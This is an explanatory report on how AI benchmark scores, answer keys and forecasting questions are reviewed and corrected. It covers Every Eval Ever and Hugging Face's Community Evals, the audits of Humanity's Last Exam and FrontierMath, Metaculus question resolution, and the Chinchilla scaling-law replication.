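### Who decides when a record is disputed

Every Eval Ever has three governance roles. Core maintainers review contributions, release new versions of the format and make the final decision on contested proposals. Contributors supply data, converters, documentation or ideas, and can earn co-authorship for substantial work. Community reviewers are volunteers who comment on proposals in their field. One person can hold several roles. Maintainers handle routine additions as they arrive, but changes that would break existing files first need a public proposal and discussion.

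Accepted records may not be changed, which protects the published analyses that depend on them. If a record has a small mistake, such as a misspelt model name, a new record replaces it and the two link to each other. If the data itself was faulty, a maintainer keeps the record but marks it as retracted and gives a short reason.

The values in old records do not change, but maintainers add pointers and warnings to those records, and users have to look for them. An analyst who downloads everything and ignores the retraction marks will include the faulty scores. A copy downloaded before the marks were added will not have them.

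Batzner and colleagues describe these rules for corrections and retractions as a proposal, because no one had yet disputed a record when they wrote. As an example, they imagine a contributor who copies scores from a leaderboard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The developers of one agent object that the leaderboard used an outdated version of the testing software. Another contributor replies that the entry correctly reports what the leaderboard showed at the time. Both are right, so adding more detail to the record would not settle the dispute. The maintainers would keep the entry, mark it as disputed with a link to the discussion, and invite the developers to add a score from the current version.

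This policy spares volunteers from judging between laboratories, which would take expertise and invite pressure. Forecasters still need one number for their chart, so they have to choose between the records themselves. Two careful analysts could choose different records and get different trends from the same repository.

### Scores on the model's own page

In the same month, Hugging Face announced another approach in *Community Evals* (4 February 2026). Each score is stored in a small file alongside the model it describes, and the benchmark's page gathers the scores into a leaderboard. The company planned to begin with four benchmarks.

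Community Evals lets anyone submit a score for any model on the Hub by pull request. Only the dataset, task and score are mandatory, so a score can appear without a date, settings or source. Scores appear immediately, while the pull request is still open, whereas records in Every Eval Ever wait for a maintainer. Badges show the status of each score, and Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* sets out the conditions for them.

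| Badge | Condition | What a reader still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | A digital token shows that the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with Inspect AI | Whether the settings match those of rival models |
| Community | The score comes from a pull request that is still open | Whether the score is correct |
| Leaderboard | The score links to the benchmark's dataset | Whether the score is correct |
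| Source | The score links to test logs or another outside source | Whether the source supports the number |

The "verified" badge is the only one that provides evidence about the test itself. It makes an invented number much harder to pass off as real, although it doesn't mean that someone else has repeated the test. "Verified" has a weaker meaning on the EvalEval Coalition's own site. According to the coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, a result earns the mark there when an organisation submits it through its official Hugging Face account. The mark establishes who sent the score, so a developer that exaggerated its own results would still qualify.

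The two systems also differ in who can remove a score. In Community Evals, a model's author can close the pull request for a disputed score, which takes the score off the page. Benchmark maintainers can also hide a model from their leaderboard if they doubt its reported results, according to a newer version of Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*. The other models then move up, and the hidden model's own page stops showing its scores on that benchmark. If someone had submitted LLaMA's 48.8 under these rules, Meta could have closed the request and left only the higher score on display. The change history would still show this, but a forecaster who downloaded the leaderboard would not see it.

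Contributors can now submit results to both Every Eval Ever and Hugging Face. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that turns a full record into the short file Hugging Face requires, with a link back to the original. Before submitting, the program checks the scores already on the model's page and in open pull requests. It marks identical scores as present and different ones as conflicts, then waits for the contributor's approval. Results from a single test run can therefore appear in both places.

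The converter handles four benchmarks and skips any model without a page on the Hub. This excludes many of the best-known systems, because companies usually don't create Hub pages for models whose parameters they keep private. GPT-4o, the most frequently tested model in Every Eval Ever, is private in this sense. A forecaster who relied on Community Evals alone would mostly see progress among models that anyone can download.

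## How crowd-written benchmark problems are reviewed

A correctly copied and fully documented score can still be misleading if the benchmark's answer key is wrong. In crowd-written benchmarks, contributors write the answers, often on subjects that few other people know well enough to check.

### What wrong answers do to a trend

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and the key is wrong for 20 of them. A model that answers all 100 correctly scores only 80. In general, the expected score is

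(1 − e)a + em

where a is the share of sound problems that the model can solve, e is the share of problems with wrong keys, and m is the chance that the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the answer is an exact number or expression, m is usually close to zero. The table assumes that it is zero.

| Problems the model can solve | Score | Real failure rate | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
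| 5% | 4% | 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 60% | 25% | 40% |
| 95% | 76% | 5% | 24% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% | 20% |

While models are weak, the wrong answer keys lower their scores by about a point, which nobody is likely to notice. The distortion grows as models improve. Between the third and fourth rows, the real failure rate falls by a factor of five, but the apparent rate falls by less than half. A forecaster who sees scores level off just below 80 could easily conclude that the remaining problems are beyond current methods.

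A forecasting question on when a model will score 90% would also be flawed, because no model could reach 90% by solving the problems correctly. A model that scored 90% would have reproduced some of the wrong answers in the published key, most likely because its developer had trained it on that key. A score above the ceiling is therefore a reason to suspect the model's training data.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

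The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, organised Humanity's Last Exam through an open call that offered prizes and co-authorship. The *Nature* version of their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives the numbers at each stage.

| Stage | Number | Next check |
|---|---|---|
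| Attempts by contributors | More than 70,000 | Several leading models try the question |
| Submissions that defeated the models | About 13,000 | Reviewers with graduate degrees grade and help refine them |
| Candidates | About 6,000 | Organisers and expert reviewers approve the final set |
| Public questions | 2,500 | Users report errors after release |

The organisers also kept some approved questions for the private set.

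A multiple-choice question could pass the first check if the models did worse on average than random guessing, even if a model sometimes answered it correctly. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding answer options. The 70,000 attempts therefore probably include many versions of the same question. Repeated editing is also risky because a contributor can make a question harder for models by making it ambiguous.

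In the first round of human review, reviewers mainly helped contributors write clear questions with a single answer. They had much less opportunity to check the answers, and Phan and colleagues did not require them to verify any that would take more than about five minutes.

The five-minute limit kept the work manageable. If a full check takes two hours, checking each of the 13,000 submissions once would take 26,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. But reviewers could not redo a long calculation or search a specialised literature in five minutes. They could judge whether a question looked sound, but had to take the contributor's word for much of the rest.

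### Why hard-looking questions are often faulty

Adversarial filtering keeps only the problems that current models fail. This removes easy problems, but it also keeps nearly every problem with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers correctly is marked as failing.

Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and 5% have wrong keys. The models fail 20% of the sound questions, and their answers disagree with the key on 98% of the faulty ones. Then

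P(wrong key | models fail) = (0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.049 / 0.239 ≈ 20.5%

The filter keeps 190 of the 950 sound questions and 49 of the 50 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to about 20% without adding any new errors. These numbers are invented, but the 24% of questions that pass is not far from the 19% of attempts that passed in Humanity's Last Exam.

Better models make the problem worse. If they fail only 5% of the sound questions, about 48 of those pass the filter along with the same 49 faulty ones, so just over half of the remaining questions have wrong answer keys. Careful peer review matters more after such a filter than before it. In the first example, reviewers who caught half of the wrong keys and rejected nothing else would still leave an error rate of 11%.

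Filtering also lowers the first scores in a trend. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8.0%. The organisers say these low scores are partly by design, because they had tried to remove questions that existing models could answer. GPT-5, which came out after the exam, scored 25.3%, and some of that rise reflects the artificially low starting point. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* warns against reading much into small changes near zero.

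### How many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong?

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The audit covered 321 text-only questions, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). FutureHouse used Crow, its agent for searching scientific papers, and independent specialists. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The verdict on the remaining 20% depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence.

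The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the more exact figure of 29%, or roughly 93 questions, and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set. The method was well suited to finding factual mistakes that a five-minute review would miss. It is less conclusive for questions based on unpublished research, which the exam's rules allowed, because a contradictory paper could be out of date and the contributor could be right.

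The organisers replied with their own check of questions in these fields, in which Phan and colleagues put the error rate at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as faulty. An answer that most experts accept may well be correct, so 18% is probably the better estimate of how many answer keys are wrong. But the exam's questions are supposed to have one unambiguous answer, and a question that divides specialists doesn't meet that standard. The 25% figure, which is close to FutureHouse's result, is therefore the better guide to how many questions to repair or remove.

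Phan and colleagues audited two samples of 200 questions and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the whole exam. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about five percentage points. If the estimate holds for all 2,500 questions, about 385 answers are disputed, and a model that always agreed with the experts would score about 85%.

The organisers had meanwhile run a bug bounty, inviting the public to report errors, and had revised the questions. They also planned HLE-Rolling, a version that would keep changing. IntuitionLabs says it launched in October 2025. Forecasters who combine scores from the fixed and rolling versions could mistake a change in the questions for a change in the models.

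### A second audit of all 2,500 questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They work at the Chinese company Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models, so they had an interest in the results. Outside specialists first judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models then each tried the question eight times, and internal experts decided whether to accept it. The experts accepted 668 questions unchanged.

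For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections. Models generated more, and internal experts chose from or combined the proposals. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained uncertain because, for instance, the experts disagreed or nobody available had the right knowledge.

Many revisions changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on a model's score, so it does not follow that only 27% of the exam's answers were correct. The published results imply that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a change to their wording or answer, which could affect scores. For most models, the gain across the whole text-only exam was about 26% of the gain on those questions.

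The last column below uses this 26% to estimate each model's score on all the questions whose wording and answer stayed the same.

| Model | Original exam | Revised exam | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | Other questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
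| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

The six models kept the same order on the full exam, though the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, within the range of its rivals' gains, so the revision does not appear to have favoured it.

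More surprisingly, the last two columns show that Grok 4.1 scores about 24% on the other questions but 43% on the changed ones. The six models' scores are also much closer together on the changed questions. Many of these questions may have been fairly easy and passed the original filter only because their answer keys were wrong, as the Bayesian calculation predicts. The new keys may also favour answers that models tend to give, because the instructions for the AI-assisted repairs included earlier model responses. Both explanations could be true, and only specialists who repeat the work without seeing any model's answer could tell them apart.

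Wrong answers made up about 70% to 97% of the answer faults in the revised questions, depending on the field. Some problem statements were faulty too. One chemistry question gave contradictory molecular masses, so it had no solution until the experts corrected them.

Another question was about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts words and a second accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the second would accept the words if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which follows from the mathematics of the method. An engineer who had measured the rate on real chips might still defend the original answer, and clearer wording would have prevented the dispute.

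The audit is least informative in subjects where experts found answers hardest to verify. In physics, engineering and the humanities, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers to questions that had not been accepted unchanged remained uncertain, so the true ceiling on scores in those subjects is unknown.

### FrontierMath's corrected edition

Wrong answers also survived in FrontierMath, a smaller collection of problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI developed it with funding from OpenAI. The original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Models may run code while they work and must submit a short program that returns the answer.

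Checking such an answer is slow because a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. At five hours each, solving the first 300 problems again would take 1,500 hours.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. On 12 June, it released a corrected edition. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes for all four tiers.

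| Tier | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The human reviewers either found more errors than the software had flagged or also corrected some that were not fatal. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 but only 5 of the 128 in the easier tiers, which suggests that Tier 4 problems were harder to repair.

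The changelog does not break these counts down into errors in problem statements and errors in answers. According to systems-analysis.ru, a secondary source, the new edition changed both problem statements and the procedures for evaluating answers. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a marketing company's blog, describes the errors as small but critical. This is plausible, because one missing condition can change a problem's answer or allow several answers.

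Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly similar. A stable ranking is weak evidence that an answer key is sound, because errors that lower every model's score by about the same proportion leave the order unchanged even when the scores are badly off.

The level of the scores matters more for forecasts. Digital Applied reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected Tier 4 with 88%. If all 19 faulty problems in the original tier had been impossible to get right, no model could have exceeded 62%. The real ceiling was probably higher, since some errors may have left the expected answer unchanged. Still, a forecaster who read the old scores as a share of solvable problems would have underestimated how close models were to finishing the tier.

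Scores from the two editions do not belong on the same trend line. Epoch AI has recalculated scores for a selection of notable models and keeps the first edition available. A forecaster can use only the models with corrected scores, but the series will be shorter.

### Checks that work out the answer again

The auditors compared the official answers with separate evidence, which is how they found errors that the first reviews had missed. FutureHouse searched the literature, Alibaba's reviewers had models solve the questions again, and Epoch AI combined an AI-assisted search for errors with human review.

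Reviewers can look for errors in an answer key by checking the questions where models disagree with it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well language models reason about statistics, used this method on 73 multiple-choice questions from existing exams. Its researchers manually checked every question that at most one model had answered correctly and confirmed two wrong keys. The other low-scoring questions were hard, depended on images, or referred to other exam questions that the models couldn't see. Adversarial filtering, by contrast, keeps questions because models fail them.

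Capable models make this search much more efficient. In the benchmark with 20 wrong keys among 100 problems, a model that solves 10% of the sound problems disagrees with the key on 72 of them and on the 20 faulty ones. Reviewers then have 92 problems to check, and 22% of those have a wrong key. A model that solves 90% of the sound problems disagrees on 8 of them and on the same 20 faulty ones, so reviewers have only 28 to check, and 71% of those have a wrong key. This may help explain why an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath was worthwhile by 2026, when models could solve many of the problems.

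The method misses a wrong answer key if the model makes the same mistake as the contributor. It can also introduce errors if maintainers accept the model's answer without checking it, so a specialist still needs to settle disagreements.

Outsiders can check a benchmark's questions for errors only if they can see them. FutureHouse and Alibaba could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its 2,500 main questions are public. All but 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are private, so finding errors is mostly left to Epoch AI.

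After choosing the finalists and before releasing them, maintainers could also have a second specialist solve each question without seeing the contributor's answer. They would then investigate any difference between the two answers. At two hours per question, this would take 5,000 hours for the 2,500 public questions in Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 26,000 hours for all the submissions that reached human review.

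## How forecasting questions are proposed and resolved

The answer to a forecasting question arrives months or years after the question is written. Until then, reviewers can check only the resolution criteria, and they have to guess which outcomes those criteria will need to cover. A benchmark problem already has an answer when it is written, so a second specialist can check the answer key before release.

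### Six ways a question can fail

Terraform and Goldhaber released their database of 76 AI questions in 2019. They had found that most public AI questions, and many of their own, had faults that made the forecasts less informative, and they sorted these faults into six kinds.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A key term has several meanings | "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or "hardcoded knowledge" |
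| Underspecification | The criteria don't cover a plausible outcome | A study finds that commercial speech recognition beats humans in a few settings and loses in most |
| Spurious resolution | An event fits the wording but misses the point | An AI lab counts as nationalised because the US government took over General Motors, which researches self-driving cars |
| Trivial pathway | An unrelated cause decides the outcome | A superhuman Angry Birds agent depends on whether any capable team enters the contest |
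| Badly set parameter | The threshold leaves little real uncertainty, or an odd case decides it | The date when 100% of jobs can be automated depends on a few strange jobs, while 99.999% would avoid them |
| Bad incentive | The best-scoring answer differs from the forecaster's belief | "Will the world end in 2024?" |

The problem in the last example also applies to questions about AI catastrophe, though the example itself isn't about AI. Forecasters who enter the lowest possible probability lose nothing if they are wrong, because nobody will be left to score them.

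Trivial pathways are the hardest problem for a reviewer to notice, because a question can have one even when its wording is clear. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that current methods could produce the Angry Birds agent and a 30% chance that a capable team will try. The probability of a yes is then 24%. If she becomes 95% sure that the methods would work, it rises only to 28.5%. If she instead raises the 30% to 90% because a strong team announces that it will enter, it rises to 72%. Changes in the forecast would therefore mostly reflect news about the contest rather than AI progress.

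In a similar example about training compute, the database's makers considered asking whether there would be a two-year period before 2024 in which the compute of the largest AI experiment failed to grow 32-fold (a doubling time of 4.8 months). The answer could depend on how often companies happen to run very large experiments, which is a poor measure of the chip costs and engineering that drive the trend.

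According to Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, a good question about an important event E should have P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) both close to one, where Y is a yes resolution. The Angry Birds question fails the first condition because the capability could exist without anyone demonstrating it, and the General Motors case fails the second.

The database's makers gave each question a "robustness" rating, their overall estimate of how well it avoided these faults. They had improved many of the criteria through discussion with forecasters and tightened questions taken from other collections. But they were rating questions they had written or edited themselves, so the rating was no substitute for independent peer review.

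Outsiders who wanted to change or add questions emailed a list of edits, and the maintainers could then make them editors. The initial check was therefore on the contributor, and the announcement described no review of the changes that person made later.

### A mathematics question with three routes to yes

One question rated highly robust asked whether, by 2021, a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam. As a headline, this has several of the faults in the table. The detailed criteria let it resolve yes in any of three ways:

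1. A credible report shows a score of at least 70% on a set of tasks from a 2019 DeepMind paper.
2. A council of experts judges it 95% likely that a sufficiently competent laboratory could build such a model if it tried.
3. A council judges, with 95% confidence, that a model's result on another benchmark is equally impressive.

The second route covers the case where nobody runs the test, and the third covers the case where researchers move on to a different benchmark. Both need someone to judge, so the database's makers set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council. Its members were volunteers with technical expertise in AI, and any forecasting project could ask them for a verdict. They were meant to judge counterfactuals and comparisons between benchmarks, settle disputed terms, and assess matters that are hard to turn into an event, such as how plausible a research agenda looks after three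 years.

The council's judgement brings the question closer to what people want to know, but forecasters now have to predict both the technology and what the council's members will count as a "sufficiently competent" laboratory or an "equally impressive" result. The criteria also leave open how to combine the members' views. If five members put the chance at 99%, 99%, 97%, 90% and 80%, a majority is above the 95% threshold, but the average is 93%. The organisers also said they might prepare a briefing for the council, and its content could change the result of a close vote.

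The makers acknowledged that even with a perfect council, the winning score on a benchmark would tend to overstate progress in mathematics, because the top model may owe part of its lead to overfitting.

The AI Forecasting Dictionary was meant to reduce the number of cases that need a judge. For example, it defined a job as "automatable" if a machine could outperform the median worker with up to six months' training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. It listed elevator operator as a job that met this definition as of 2019, and ambulance driver as one that did not. Parallel, the company behind these tools, released the dictionary under an open licence, and anyone could propose a definition.

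Definitions improve with use, but a forecaster has to be scored on the definition that applied at the time. Parallel's *Guidelines* use version numbers for this. Question writers add a tag naming the version and use "^" to mark any term they use in a different sense. Writers who leave out the number get the latest stable version and accept the risk that a definition will change after a forecast is made. The dictionary's site still lists version 0.3.0 as the latest release and describes it as not yet stable.

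### From proposal to resolution on Metaculus

Any logged-in user can propose a public question on Metaculus. Community-elected volunteer moderators usually review it within a week or two, according to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, and may edit it, approve it or ask for changes. In an older discussion thread, Metaculus' *What are some suggestions for questions to launch*, the AI team invited brief, rough ideas and offered to write the criteria itself. Moderators now reject proposals that are far from ready, so contributors do more of the drafting.

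The moderators work from Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*. They check that the headline makes neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than the criteria, that dates are absolute, and that the outcome doesn't depend on somebody saying particular words. If a question names a source, they ask whether the question's author wants to predict what the source will report or what is actually true. The default is what is actually true, and a moderator who wants to make an exception should get a second opinion. The checklist has no item for trivial pathways, which would be hard to catch with a yes-or-no check.

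Moderators also turn down questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the subject is important enough. Humanity's Last Exam has a similar five-minute limit for its reviewers. The moderators' limit favours questions that can be settled by a number someone else publishes, such as a benchmark score, over questions that need an investigation. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), an open list of suggestions, includes some of these harder questions, marks them as possibly unresolvable and proposes paying a forecasting group to work on them.

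Once a question is open, Metaculus strongly discourages changing it, because people have already forecast on the old text. Administrators can still issue a clarification, and are most willing to when the question is new, when its criteria contradict each other, or when they can add a missing detail without altering the meaning much. If a fix would be unfair to people who relied on a different reading, administrators may have to leave the question unchanged and void it at the end.

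Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a public question. They resolve it as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and annul it if the facts are clear but its criteria don't determine the resolution. Forecasters get no score in either case. For questions that might be among the 1% with the most impact, Metaculus can name a Resolution Council of one or more people in the criteria.

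Some questions can in practice resolve as yes but not as no, so they either resolve as yes or are annulled. Forecasters are then scored only if the answer is yes, so their best strategy is to enter a probability near 100% whatever they believe. The question about the end of the world creates the opposite incentive, to enter a probability near 0%, because forecasters can be scored only if the answer is no.

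A forecaster who disagrees with a resolution can tag the administrators in a comment. Moderators mediate the discussion but can't settle the dispute. Metaculus' *Community Guidelines* ask people who argue for an outcome to declare how many points they would gain from it. Objections first raised after a question has closed need stronger evidence than those raised while it was open, which encourages people to report faults early. Administrators can reverse a mistaken resolution, but this means the organisation that resolved the question also makes the final decision on the dispute.

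Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that users of prediction markets and Metaculus constantly run into gamed resolution criteria. Metaculus defends following the text closely as a matter of fairness and compares the criteria to a legal contract. Fairness is a good reason to score forecasters by the wording, but a question resolved this way may not tell someone who read only the headline what they wanted to know about AI.

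Software may soon do much of the drafting and checking. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write varied questions and later resolve them. Earlier automated systems mostly used regular data such as weather and stock prices, where people seldom dispute what a question means.

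### The "weakly general AI" question

About 1,800 people have forecast on Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which makes it one of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus. It opened in January 2020. The original version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had the same kind of test under a grander title. A single system must be able to:

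- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, from images of the pages;
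- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or report its progress in the game.

The Loebner Prize no longer exists. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a critique from May 2023, a program in the traditional final faced four judges for 25 minutes each and had to fool half of them. Its author considered this the hardest of the four criteria because judges could probe any weakness they found. A system might also have to hide knowledge that few people have, such as the exact population of Norway. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as Ambiguous. The weakly general AI question avoids that outcome because it includes the phrase "of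 the type", but somebody has to decide which tests are of that type.

Forecasters seem to have read the phrase generously. In October 2025, their median date for meeting all four criteria was 17 October 2027. The median on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029, about 19 months later, even though that question covers a single test. Only 175 people had forecast on that question, so some of the gap may come from who took part.

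The original wording of the mathematics criterion also requires the training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on a large part of the web probably exceeds this limit, and would therefore fail the criterion even with a perfect score. Copies of the criteria quoted in online discussions differ on whether they include the limit.

Montezuma's Revenge has drawn a different objection. In the discussion *Is weakly general AI already possible*, one commenter thought that if OpenAI could already build a weakly general AI, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when anyone would find it worthwhile, as with Angry Birds. A trader on the Manifold prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on no because of Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system rule. That market's outcome depended on agreement among "industry experts", and another trader refused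 to bet because they considered such experts biased.

By February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) was relaying a claim by the business professor Ethan Mollick that only the Atari game remained. The source is weak, and the claim combines results from three models (GPT-4.5 on the Turing test, GPT-3 on the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 on the SAT), while the question requires a single model.

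Removing a single criterion can change a forecast substantially, even if the forecaster's beliefs about AI stay the same. Suppose a forecaster gives some system a 70% chance of meeting the Turing criterion by the end of 2027, 99% for each of the Winograd and SAT criteria, and 60% for the game. If the four are independent, the chance of meeting them all is 41%, and her median date falls after 2027. Without the game, the chance is 69%, and the median falls before the end of 2027. The effect is smaller if a system that meets one criterion is more likely to meet the others.

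The actual median has moved in both directions. The Decoder once reported that it had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. On Metaculus, the median was 2 May 2027 in July 2025, 23 June 2028 on 20 June 2026, and 3 September 2027 in the latest reading, from October 2026. The middle half of that latest distribution runs from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029.

This median is only about six weeks earlier than it was a year before. Over the same year, the median for a stricter Metaculus question on "general AI" became more than two and a half years earlier, moving from June 2033 to 8 November 2030. Doubts about the Atari game and the defunct prize could explain why the weaker question's date hardly changed, although a date less than two years away also has less room to move.

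The October 2026 reading also puts a quarter of the probability on dates that had already passed. Some of this may come from old forecasts that nobody updated, but it can also be a sensible belief, because the question resolves to the day when developers first publicly described a qualifying system, even if the judgement that it qualifies comes later. That judgement could rest on a demonstration or just on a "confident credible statement" by the developers. In a dispute, the original criteria call for a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses, which Metaculus' current guidelines would not allow in a new question.

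## How outsiders review forecasting models and methods

A published forecasting model can give a wrong date even if all its inputs are right. Its authors may have chosen a curve for no good reason, or their program may have stopped before it found the best fit. A reviewer can check a single compute estimate by opening the source and repeating a calculation, but checking a model requires questioning the assumptions, running the code, testing the results against past data, and comparing the code with the written description, which is all most readers see.

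### A scaling law rebuilt from a chart

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law, which people named after the language model that the team trained to test it. They wanted to know how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models and estimated the answer by three methods, one of which was to fit a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

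L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens. The formula is especially useful to forecasters because it covers any combination of N and D. But it implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio the team had used for Chinchilla.

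In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the Chinchilla scaling formula. They did not have the original data, so they extracted it from a chart in the original paper's PDF. Each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale had only 256 colours, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 dots, set aside five outliers and refitted the formula to the rest.

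| Quantity | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

For a model like Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the two versions of the formula predict similar losses of 1.92 and 1.97. They differ much more on the value of extra text. The original predicts that unlimited text would lower the loss by a further 0.14, while the new version predicts only 0.08. Anyone who used the original to forecast the benefit of more data would have expected nearly twice the improvement that the new version predicts.

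A reader could also have noticed a warning sign in the original paper without any data. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how fast model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues' interval was about 50 times wider. Such intervals shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so one as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs.

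One of the original lead authors, Sebastian Borgeaud, explained the problem on Twitter within weeks. The team's program had averaged the errors across models instead of adding them. This made each improvement look so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. It also stopped early in the repeated fits used to calculate the interval, so the results hardly varied and the interval was far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues could reproduce the published values by making the same mistake.

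They also found that rounding caused more of the error than early stopping did. The paper gave β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data term about 13% too large. By the measure of fit in their May 2024 revision, rounding caused about 87% of the gap between the printed formula and the best one. Early stopping caused the rest, and also led to the misleading advice to use 70 tokens per parameter.

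Epoch AI had its own reasons to check the law, because its upper bound on the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers relied on the faulty values. Besiroglu and colleagues list this bound among the results of several earlier studies that used those values, and warn that many of these results might need revision.

Others then checked the replication or extended it. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla scaling* (2024) extracted the data again within two weeks, directly from the PDF. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, reused the replicators' code to study a discrepancy in model sizes. For all 50 models listed, a standard calculation gave a different size from the one Hoffmann and colleagues had reported, by as much as 15.2%. When Schaeffer's team refitted the formula with the other sizes, the ratio of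 about 20 tokens per parameter still held.

That ratio is still uncertain for models much larger than those in the original experiment. For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the curve fits of one of the two methods that had supported the ratio of 20.

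### The AI 2027 timelines model

Critics of Chinchilla accepted its formula and disputed only the values in it, but critics of *AI 2027* questioned whether its formula made sense at all. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, in April 2025. The group supported it with research appendices and simulation code, including a forecast of when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

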